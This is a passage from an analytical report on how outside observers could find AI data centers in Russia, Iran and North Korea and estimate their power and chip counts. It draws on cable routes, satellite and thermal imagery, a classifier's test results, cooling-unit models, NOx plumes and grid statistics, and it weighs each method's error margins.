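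The landing points are documented, but the routes drawn between them are only approximate. In *Navigating Hostile Waters*, an article on cables in the Gulf, TeleGeography notes that its mapped routes are stylized and do not show the cables' actual positions. Official descriptions also need checking. A 2023 paper in the database of APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, gives the Polar Express delay as less than 90 milliseconds. Light takes about 63 milliseconds to travel the cable's 12,650 km of fiber, or about 126 milliseconds for a round trip. If the figure covers the whole cable, it must be the one-way delay. Ping times measure the round trip, so an observer who compared them with this figure would expect replies much sooner than is physically possible.

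The news site NoonPost lists Bandar Abbas, an Iranian city on the Strait of Hormuz, as a landing point of FALCON, a cable system that links India, the Gulf and Egypt. It also describes a ring of cables owned by Gulf Bridge International that connects Iran to its Arab neighbours. This fits the routing data, which list the company as a supplier of Iran's main gateway operator. But carriers rent capacity from one another, so a route through Gulf Bridge International may not use the company's own cable. Tehran is more than 1,000 km from Bandar Abbas, so if Tehran uses the landing point, a domestic line must carry traffic between the two cities. The path of that line is an inference unless an operator's map or another record shows it.

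### Which North Korean routes are documented

The best-documented foreign cable enters North Korea from Russia. *Hidden Enablers*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia began supplying internet access in 2017 by installing fiber across the bridge between the two countries. The location is plausible because the bridge carried a railway, and TransTelecom, the supplier visible in the routing tables, belongs to Russian Railways. The date is less certain because the cable may have been installed before the first route over it became public.

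The evidence is weaker farther inland. A cable from the bridge could follow the railway down the east coast before turning towards Pyongyang, or it could join an existing line much sooner, but both paths are inferred. The exact crossing from China is also inferred, and the railway bridge between Dandong and Sinuiju is an obvious candidate.

For North Korea's domestic network, 38 North cites a state news report from September 1995 that a fiber telephone project had been completed. The United Nations Development Programme helped build the backbone, which later expanded to cities across the country. 38 North estimates that it now reaches most government offices, official organisations and educational institutions in towns and cities. Its reach in rural areas is unclear.

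Cell towers are easier to map because they stand above ground. 38 North's *North Korean Cellular Coverage in 2026* is based on more than 1,400 base stations in satellite images. A typical rural site has a small building, solar panels and a transmission tower. The new map has about 400 more locations than the 2022 map, but some are older stations revealed by sharper images. 38 North expects that it missed some stations and may have mistaken some broadcasting relays for base stations. Antennas on city rooftops are probably harder to recognise than towers in fields.

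The tower map shows where people can probably get a signal, but not how the towers connect to the rest of the network. A base station can use fiber or a radio link to another tower, so drawing a cable between two neighbouring towers would be guesswork. Satellite images also don't show what equipment is running, so 38 North could not determine from them whether Koryolink, one of North Korea's two mobile operators, had launched 4G service.

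### From a cable to a building

A cable map helps most where there are few cables. A large new building in the Russian Arctic would probably need to connect to one of a handful of known lines, and construction crews might leave a visible trench between the two. Observers could therefore start searching satellite images near landing points and along inland routes. This approach would help little in a North Korean city, because the backbone also serves schools and government offices.

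A cable near a site usually has an ordinary explanation, even in the Arctic. Russia built Polar Express to serve ports, Kamchatka and Sakhalin, so its landing station in Tiksi is not evidence of a data center there. Public maps seldom show the final stretch from a main cable to a customer's building, and several buildings may share that stretch.

Data centers can be far from the nearest border crossing or landing station. An extra 1,000 km of fiber adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, which hardly matters to someone waiting for an AI model's answer. It matters even less for training if all the chips are in one building. An operator can therefore choose a site for its electricity supply and extend the fiber to it. A training cluster that receives its data on physical drives could manage with a radio or satellite link, so observers can't rule out a site just because they know of no cable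 nearby.

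## Finding data centers in satellite imagery

An analyst who reads that a company is building a data center near a certain town can look for the building in satellite images of the area. Confirming reported sites this way is now routine, and it has a precedent in nuclear inspection. Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Without a reported location, the analyst would have to search a whole country for buildings that might be data centers, which is much harder. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that also analyses images of nuclear sites, concludes that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch.

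### What a data center looks like from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, most of them diesel, stand in rows alongside, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A nearby substation should connect the site to the grid, and in the United States it is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the main hall tends to be the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. If only trucks and loading bays are visible around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse.

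Each of these features also occurs at other kinds of sites. Factories have substations, and hospitals have backup generators. A substation next to a data hall may also serve a neighbouring site. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that cooling may be the best way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. According to the paper, satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center runs AI.

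Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, provides free images in which each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. Google's cooling towers in Omaha have fans 5.5 meters across, so one fan would fill about a quarter of a pixel. In a commercial image with 30-centimeter pixels, each fan is about 18 pixels wide, so the fans are easy to count. The Federation's study recommends a resolution of at least 50 centimeters for identifying a data center's main features. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers generally show up clearly only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

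Cooling equipment is less distinctive at smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared data centers of three sizes, using manufacturers' specifications and a survey of American commercial buildings.

| Power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Very large commercial buildings |
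| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

One paper calculates that a 10-megawatt facility fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual. However, 3 percent of two million small buildings would still be 60,000, so an analyst would also have to consider the number and size of the towers. The paper includes no comparable survey of Russian or Iranian buildings. The smallest facility in the table fits inside a 12-meter container and has no distinctive external features.

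### From a lead to a building

Epoch AI gets leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and its own earlier research. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its analysts knew that some were in Madison County, so they looked through images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. They confirmed this by matching the buildings to an Amazon data center in Indiana that they had already identified.

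Epoch AI searches for data centers using Google Earth and Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show cooling units, but they are updated often enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the roof. Once Epoch AI has a location, it buys existing high-resolution images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, or orders new ones, to look for the cooling units, generators and substation. If the image search fails, the analysts go back to documents, because a building permit often gives a more precise address. They sometimes also use drone footage.

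The Mississippi search was easier because the analysts knew the county and what the company's buildings look like. Someone looking for a state-run data center in Iran might have neither clue. A known site can still lead to others nearby. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Free images can also help date a site. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 images to track a vegetation index that compares how much red and near-infrared light the ground reflects. At nineteen sites, the index showed a detectable break when construction began, between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen sites lost substantial vegetation, and the loss was confined to the building site. Janosov already knew where the data centers were, but in a country-wide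 search, every new warehouse or housing estate would produce the same signal. A data center in the Iranian desert might produce almost no signal because there is little vegetation to lose.

### How much Epoch AI's database covers

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. On 3 December 2026, its estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database, *AI Data Centers*, listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026, but most of the database is still American.

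The 46 percent is a share of computing capacity, not of buildings, so a single huge campus can count for more than dozens of small sites. Epoch AI gets the world total from its data on chip sales. With few exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It prioritizes the largest sites but accepts smaller ones outside the United States to make coverage more even.

None of this shows how likely Epoch AI is to find a data center that nobody has written about. Some of the missing capacity is probably in well-known buildings that Epoch AI has not yet analysed, and some is in sites below 100 megawatts, which it says could add up to a significant total. The rest may be in places that have never appeared in the news or in a database. Missing every AI data center in Iran would barely change Epoch AI's global figure, because Iran probably has a very small share of the world's AI chips.

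The method has had some success in less open countries. CivAI's *Weekly Links (12/5/25)* (2025) mentions that Epoch AI used satellite images to detect a Chinese data center. The one-line notice doesn't specify whether the search began with a news report or a known address, so it is weak evidence that the researchers could find an unreported site.

### Two well-known sites seen from space

The Federation of American Scientists' study examines only two data centers, and both were public knowledge. One is a 100-megawatt site that Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and the other is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

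In Ajman, satellite images conflict with part of Khazna's account of its construction progress. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Because of the 18-day gap, that image alone doesn't disprove the claim, but the steel frame was still incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company also moved its completion date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the later date fits the images better.

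The Ajman site would have been hard to find without the announcement. The earliest image, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards, some vehicles and a few white storage units near a housing development. An analyst could have seen that someone was about to build something, but could not have known what.

Construction images might also help analysts estimate a data center's capacity, because the foundations may show how builders plan to arrange the racks. Once the roof is on, analysts have to rely on older images, which exist only if a satellite photographed the site while the foundations were visible. The outside of a finished data center changes much less, and cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there.

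Local residents and environmental groups wanted to know how many gas turbines xAI was using at Colossus. The company had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a hired aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. Satellite images would probably have been good enough to count them. By October, a satellite image showed 12, within the company's new limit of 15. Unlike the residents, observers of Russia, Iran or North Korea usually can't send an aircraft or check their count against a permit.

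Both cases show that satellite images can correct or confirm what a company says about a known site. The cases don't provide a detection rate, because the author already had the addresses. The study's visual guidelines come mainly from large American data centers and a few foreign ones, and according to the study, layouts vary between companies and countries.

### Clymer's classifier

A country-wide search would need software to examine most of the images. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published code for a data center classifier, a program that decides whether an image shows a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite his code repository, report that the classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

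These results are the empirical basis for Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, which they acknowledge rests on a single analysis. They don't say how the classifier works, what data Clymer trained it on, how many large facilities were in the sample or whether he tested it on sites outside the training data. They also don't give a false positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program mistakes for data centers. That rate matters because a program that flagged every building would also find all the large data centers.

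Four small sites are too few to establish that the program can't find small data centers. A program that finds half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). The strength of the result for large sites depends on how many were tested. If there were 20, a program that finds 86 percent of large data centers would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding them all (0.86²⁰).

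The sample also had no facility between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results don't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten have a separate, physical reason for choosing 10 megawatts. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller facilities tend to use equipment that is common on other buildings. Detection therefore plausibly drops for smaller facilities, but the exact threshold could well differ in a cold country or with another classifier.

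### False alarms in a country-wide search

Even a very accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, because almost all buildings are something else. Consider a hypothetical country with 2 million candidate buildings, of which 5 are large AI data centers. Suppose the classifier finds all five and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, so it wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand:

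False alarms = (2,000,000 − 5) × 0.001 ≈ 2,000

Share of flagged buildings that are data centers = 5 ÷ (5 + 2,000) ≈ 0.25 percent

An analyst would have to check about 400 buildings for each real data center. At half an hour per building, the whole list would take about 1,000 hours, which is 25 weeks for one person or one week for a team of 25. If each building also needed a new high-resolution image at $500, that would cost about $1 million. A government could afford this, but a week might be too long in an emergency.

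The false positive rate is an assumption, and measuring one this low takes a large test. Clymer would need to run his program on about 3,000 ordinary buildings with no false alarms to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent. The test buildings should also come from the country being mapped, because a program that has learned to recognise warehouses in Ohio may do worse on Soviet-era factories.

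Analysts could first narrow the search to large buildings near high-voltage lines. If that left 20,000 candidates, the same false positive rate would produce only 20 false alarms. The rate would probably rise, because the remaining buildings would be the factories and cold stores that most resemble data centers. Analysts would also miss any data center that was small or generated its own power.

Software has already searched large areas for sites other than data centers. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide, using models trained on examples from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map. It needed a separate model to remove false positives, and it notes that filtering them takes considerable labor. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 1.3 million image tiles from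 five regions of South and Central Asia, at about 15 centimeters per pixel.

Solar panels, wind turbines and brick kilns are easier to detect automatically than data centers because they stand in the open, look similar from one site to the next, and provide many more training examples. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The Federation's study says that automated detection would need many training images and describes its practical use as "primarily conceptual at present".

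### Searching Russia, Iran and North Korea

Epoch AI's procedure would probably work best for Russia's commercial data centers, which get the most publicity. Without American-style permits to consult, analysts could see what an operator had built but often not what it planned to build next. Analysts have fewer public leads in Iran, and in North Korea they might have to start with the images.

Cryptocurrency mines would be a particular problem in Russia. They need a lot of power and cooling, and their equipment can look much like a data center's, so an analyst could correctly identify a mine's cooling equipment and substation and still mistake it for a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. The estimate of Russian data center capacity that included mines was twice the one that left them out, so the mines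 may use about as much power as all the country's other data centers.

Substations may also be indoors. In China they are often inside a rectangular building, according to Epoch AI, although the cables coming out are still visible. The Federation's study describes indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is one reason for enclosing them. Parts of Iran have a similar climate, so a search there should not depend on finding an open yard of transformers. Operators in Siberia might enclose the equipment because of the cold.

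A cold climate could also make the cooling equipment less conspicuous, because operators can use outside air for much of the year and may need fewer or smaller chillers. It's uncertain how much this would change the view from above, but Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as operators put more power into each rack. Winter is also a bad time to look at the Russian Arctic, because ordinary satellite cameras need sunlight and the sun doesn't rise there for weeks.

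Converting an old factory into a data center would not require clearing land, the most visible stage of construction. The factory may already have a large substation and cooling equipment, so the conversion could look like routine maintenance. Old images would help if they showed an operator adding rows of chillers or generators to a building that had never needed them. According to the Federation's study, smaller data centers in existing buildings may show none of the usual signs.

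Analysts have some ways of detecting underground construction, as Scher and Thiergart note, but a tunnel's purpose is much harder to establish. A cavity under a North Korean mountain could be a storage site, a weapons factory or a shelter. An underground data center would still have to get rid of its heat, so a large one would probably need some equipment above ground, which might show up in thermal images.

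North Korea's small size makes a search by eye more realistic. 38 North's analysts mapped the country's mobile base stations from satellite images, but they knew what a typical station looked like. Nobody knows what a typical North Korean AI data center looks like, and one in a city or a military compound might look like any other official building.

Deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable when nobody is trying to hide them. If a state does try, they think observers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They stress that these judgments are very uncertain.

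### Getting the images

Commercial images cost from about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation's study. At the lowest price, one set of images would cost about 1.8 million dollars for all of North Korea, 25 million for all of Iran and more than 250 million for all of Russia. Images sharp enough to show cooling fans would probably cost more. Observers could save most of the money by leaving out mountains, forests and desert, but they might miss a remote site.

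Recent images are harder to get than old ones. Clouds and smoke can hide a site for days, and researchers on a small budget often depend on whatever images Google Earth has. Even a well-funded catalogue can have gaps of several months. When Epoch AI updated its entry for Google's Omaha data center on 3 September 2026, the latest of its five high-resolution images was from 13 May. Such coverage is often enough to follow construction, but it would not show what happened at a suspicious site in the past week.

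Companies may also hold images back during a war. Asia Times reports that American providers delayed commercial images of Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia in 2026. An observer therefore can't count on buying recent images of a conflict zone, even when a satellite has taken them. The delay doesn't establish that the companies also restricted images of Iran.

Other suppliers could fill some of the gap. Airbus is European, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a growing group of private Chinese firms that use AI to analyse satellite images and other open data. The Chinese firms might not want to help with a search in Russia or Iran, or Beijing might not let them. Sentinel-2 doesn't depend on American companies either, and its free images could show a new building, though not the cooling units beside it.

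## Estimating power draw and number of chips

Analysts can estimate how much electricity a data center's computers could use by counting its cooling units, because the operator has to install enough cooling to remove the computers' heat. To convert that power into a number of chips, analysts also have to know or guess which chips the operator installed.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch AI based its cooling model on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The model predicts how much heat one unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Epoch AI then uses two formulas:

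IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The cooling overhead corrects for this and should lie between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators. It cites an industry average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 megawatts and a 2025 average of 1.09 for Google. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than these time averages because cooling takes more power on hot days.

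Suppose an image shows 40 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.2 and a peak PUE of 1.4,

IT power = 1.5 × 40 ÷ 1.2 = 50 megawatts

Total facility power = 50 × 1.4 = 70 megawatts

The result depends on the assumed overhead. A value of 1.0 would give 60 megawatts of IT power, and 1.4 would give about 43. Operators also install spare chillers, which look the same from above as the ones in use. If eight of the 40 chillers are spares, the IT power is only 40 megawatts.

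### From megawatts to chips

A chip needs more power than its own rating, because the server around it also contains processors, memory and fans, and the data center has network and storage equipment outside the AI servers. The formula is

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the manufacturer's rating for an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14 gives about 1.45 kilowatts per installed chip, so the hypothetical site could run about 34,000 H100s on its 50,000 kilowatts.

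According to Epoch AI, about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this site, that means 36 to 70 megawatts, or roughly 25,000 to 48,000 H100s. In Iran or Russia, where documents are scarce, probably more than one estimate in five would be further off.

All of this assumes the chips are H100s, and newer ones do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, for example, estimates 151,000 H100-equivalents and 133 megawatts of IT power for a Meta data center in Utah. The table applies the ratios of H100-equivalents to megawatts from that site and Google's Omaha site to 50 megawatts. The first row is for a hypothetical older chip that needs 0.9 kilowatts when installed and has a third of an H100's performance, roughly in line with Nvidia's earlier A100.

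| Chips at the site | H100-equivalents at 50 MW |
|---|---|
| Older chips | 19,000 |
| H100s | 34,000 |
| Google's mix in Omaha, 2026 | 42,000 |
| Meta's mix at Eagle Mountain | 57,000 |
| Google's expected mix in Omaha, 2028 | 114,000 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, while the error in the power estimate spans only a factor of two. Knowing the chip type would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of the chillers. Trade records can sometimes identify the chip type.

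Koopmanschap and Barten use a simpler rule of about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which gives 10,000 H100-equivalents for 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's formula gives only about 6,900 actual H100s for 10 megawatts of IT power. The higher figure fits newer chips better, so it could overstate how much computing a state with mostly older hardware can do with the same power.

### How the cooling model has performed

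One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and Epoch AI's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit puts the towers' water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4.396 kilowatts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kilowatts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. However, Epoch AI tuned the model on its reference data, so close agreement with a known site is not an independent test. The permit also shows only how much heat the towers can remove, which may be more than the computers produce.

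Epoch AI obtained a reliable figure for cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had another value for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of that value. Product specifications suggest that larger errors are possible, because the same unit can remove between half and twice the predicted heat, depending on how the operator runs it.

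The model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's analysts later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Floor area is a useful check against errors like this. If 10 megawatts fit into about 2,000 square meters, 1.5 gigawatts would need about 300,000. But an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would look plausible, and an analyst might never notice the error.

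The model produces no estimate for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Analysts can instead multiply the number of backup generators by their capacity, since operators often install enough generators to cover peak demand. Some install far fewer, particularly at the largest AI sites. Without a permit to consult, analysts would also have to estimate each generator's capacity from its size.

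### Installed capacity and actual draw

Cooling units, generators and chip ratings indicate capacity, but the actual power draw is usually lower. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below its rating, even when the chips were almost fully busy.

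Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with published data from a cloud company that had trained models on many servers at once. Even intensive training used no more than 76 percent of the rated power on average. Estimates that assumed the full rating were off by 27 to 37 percent.

If the 76 percent figure applied to all the computing equipment at the hypothetical site, which has 50 megawatts of IT capacity, the equipment would draw 38 megawatts with every chip training. An analyst who starts from a measured draw can undercount the chips. If a grid company's records showed the computers using 50 megawatts, the formula would still give 34,000 H100s because it uses rated power, but the site could be running about 45,000.

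Ordinary satellite images can sometimes show whether the cooling equipment is running. At Eagle Mountain, Epoch AI noticed cars parked at the entrances of two buildings and colored streaks on many of the buildings' fans. The streaks probably appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, while the blades keep turning. Epoch AI considers the streaks and cars strong evidence that the buildings are operating. They don't show how heavily the computers are being used, and a fan could also be spinning because engineers are testing the cooling before the chips arrive.

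### Thermal images from satellites

Landsat, an American satellite program, provides free thermal images of most of the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using infrared images to detect operating data centers, because they may stay in a narrow temperature range all day. Analysts would need several images of a site within a day to test for that pattern, but Landsat 8 and 9 together image each area only once every eight days, according to the US Geological Survey. The agency also collects night-time images of active volcanoes. Similar images of suspected data centers would be useful, because the sun heats every roof during the day.

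Landsat's thermal sensor also has a coarse resolution of 100 meters, although the USGS distributes the data on a 30-meter grid, according to *30-meter Land Surface Temperature from Landsat via Progressive Self-Training Downscaling* (2026). Each measurement covers 10,000 square meters, five times the floor area that a 10-megawatt facility might need. A commercial image with 3.5-meter pixels covers the same area with more than 800 pixels.

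A large data center can still stand out in thermal satellite images. A poster on the website of HAQAST, a NASA applied science team, shows that the QTS Atlanta 1 data center was visibly warmer than its surroundings in Landsat 8 data from the first half of 2022. But any large building with a dark roof might also look warmer, and the poster doesn't separate the servers' heat from the sun's.

The Uruguayan outlet Amenaza Roboto tried to do this for a 12-megawatt data center in Pando, near Montevideo. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, published the results in 2026. The reporters compared Landsat data on the site from before construction (2000 to 2013) with data from when it was operating (2017 to 2025). They used two nearby warehouses as controls and a statistical model to account for changes in vegetation and built-up land.

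After the data center opened, the site warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings. In the model, about 0.2°C of this came from a background trend. The loss of vegetation under the building and parking lot accounted for 83 percent of the remaining 1.9°C, and the servers and their cooling accounted for the other 0.32°C. Around the warehouses, the temperature fell steadily with distance, but around the data center it stayed almost level for the first 150 meters, which the reporters attribute to hot air from the cooling equipment.

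This is careful journalism, but it has not been peer-reviewed. The reporters put the probability of a chance result at less than one in a billion, based on 32,861 temperature readings. That is probably overconfident, because many of the readings come from neighboring pixels on the same day and the study covers only one data center and two control buildings. Even if the 0.32°C figure is right, it is an average over years, so it doesn't show that Landsat could reveal whether a site was running in a given week. The study also gives no general rule for converting degrees into megawatts.

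*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering thousands of sites, reports much stronger warming. In data from NASA's MODIS sensors on a 500-meter grid, the land surface was on average about 2°C warmer after a data center began operating. Critics quoted by the Pulitzer Center object that the study doesn't separate the servers' heat from the effect of replacing vegetation with roofs and pavement. The Uruguayan result supports them, since the total warming was similar but only about a sixth of it was attributed to the servers. The study also started from a list of more than 11,000 "AI hyperscalers", while the 2023 estimate of data centers above 10 megawatts was at most 1,325. Even if that estimate was an undercount, most of the listed sites were probably much smaller than "hyperscaler" suggests.

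Commercial images should do better because they can separate a row of chillers from the roof next to it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises 3.5-meter images that show which substations and cooling systems are active, sometimes days or weeks before an operator announces that a site is open. SatVu, a British company, provides no error rate or comparison with metered power. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the image, released in December 2025, was most likely from 2023, before SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite failed. The World Meteorological Organization's catalogue entry *Satellite* lists a replacement, HotSat-2, as operational since its launch on 30 March 2026.

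For now, a sharp thermal image is better for showing that part of a site is running than for estimating how much power it uses. Thermal cameras measure the temperature of surfaces, while chillers and cooling towers release most of their heat into the air. At the same power draw, the equipment's temperature would vary with wind, humidity and the type of cooling. To convert that temperature into megawatts, someone would need thermal images of many data centers whose power draw was known when the images were taken.

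### Exhaust from on-site power plants

A data center with its own gas turbines also releases nitrogen oxides (NOx), which some satellites can measure. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the power plant that supplies Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) data center in Memphis. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. They rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged two weeks of images at a time, and subtracted the city's normal pollution. The uncorrected readings were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they corrected the results against seven American power plants with continuous emission monitors.

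They first detected a plume in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms of NOx an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times what they expected from the plant's permit, which covers 41 permanent turbines with emission controls. SpaceXAI was still using mostly temporary turbines without those controls. Emissions rose later than installed capacity, which suggests that only some of the turbines were running at first.

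By August 2026 the plant had 69 turbines with a combined rating of about 1,770 megawatts, while the data center's computing equipment needed a little under 1,000 megawatts in July. An observer who counted turbines and assumed all were running at full power would have greatly overestimated the load. Cooling and other overheads account for some of the difference, and operators also keep turbines in reserve.

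This method would not work for the hypothetical 70-megawatt site. Gauld and colleagues calculated that turbines without controls emit 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, based on their installed capacity. At that rate, the site would emit about 65 kilograms an hour, well below the random error of about 213 kilograms in a single two-week estimate. With emission controls, even a plant like the one SpaceXAI has a permit to build would be undetectable. TEMPO doesn't cover Russia, Iran or North Korea. Similar instruments in lower orbits cover the whole world but pass over each place less often. Even a detected plume would show only that something is burning fuel, not what the electricity is for.

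### Substations, power lines and night lights

Analysts can also estimate a data center's power capacity from its substations. Substation transformers reduce the voltage from the transmission line to a level the data center can use, and each has a maximum rating. Analysts can count the transformers and estimate their ratings to work out the most power the substation could deliver. Epoch AI used the substations at Stargate Abilene as one of several clues to the site's power capacity.

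The actual load may be far below that limit. An operator might install four 35-megawatt transformers at a 70-megawatt site so that two can fail without interrupting the supply. Analysts who added up the ratings would get 140 megawatts. A substation may also have capacity for buildings that the operator hasn't built yet.

Transmission lines also set an upper limit on how much power a site can draw from the grid, because a line can carry only so much at a given voltage. A new high-voltage line to a building with no obvious need for it would justify a closer look. Without such a line, a large data center would have to generate most of its own power, so analysts would look for fuel tanks, gas pipelines and turbines.

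Night-light images contain much less information about power use. A data center can draw 70 megawatts and emit hardly any visible light, while a well-lit parking lot uses very little electricity. The images are more useful for mapping power cuts. The HAQAST poster shows Houston before and during the Texas blackouts of February 2021, using nightly data from the VIIRS sensors on a 500-meter grid. If a district in Iran went dark while one site stayed lit, the site probably had its own generators or a priority connection, but it could be a hospital or military base rather than a data center.

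### Grid data and steady loads

Grid companies and governments often publish annual energy use, which analysts can divide by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, to get average power. Google's environmental study for a data center near Montevideo, for instance, gives a maximum consumption of 560 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 64 megawatts on average. The hypothetical site, with a capacity of 70 megawatts and an average draw of perhaps 50, would use about 440 gigawatt-hours a year.

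A site of that size would not be noticeable in Russia's national electricity figures. The country uses more than 1,100 terawatt-hours a year, so the site would account for about 0.04 percent, far less than the difference in consumption between a mild winter and a cold one. Russia's grid operator has published consumption by region, and a new data center could be noticeable there if the region has few people and little industry, but analysts would need to rule out a new mine, smelter or railway as the cause.

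For Iran, the most useful public information may be about shortages. In 2021, after a series of blackouts, the government banned cryptocurrency mining for about four months. Reports of power cuts can show where electricity is scarce, and a large data center in such an area would need a priority supply or its own generators. But these reports don't show who uses the remaining electricity. Unlicensed miners also hide their consumption, so an unexplained load in Iran could easily be mining rather than AI.

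The same site would use nearly 2 percent of the electricity North Korea generates, which South Korea's statistics agency estimates at roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year. The error in that estimate may be larger than the site's entire consumption, so the national total may not reveal whether such a site exists. A regular power supply to one district of Pyongyang would also be ambiguous evidence, since the state gives government offices and military factories priority for electricity too.

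Analysts with records for individual customers could look for a high load that hardly changes between day and night, since most offices and shops use much less electricity at night. But aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. So do cryptocurrency mines. The 137 American mines in the government count they cite have a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages about 75 megawatts per mine, almost the same as the hypothetical data center, so an analyst who saw only the electricity bill could not tell such a mine from a data center.

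Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets can have both chillers and steady loads similar to those of a 1-megawatt data center. Koopmanschap and Barten find no power signature that distinguishes a 100-kilowatt data center from millions of ordinary businesses.

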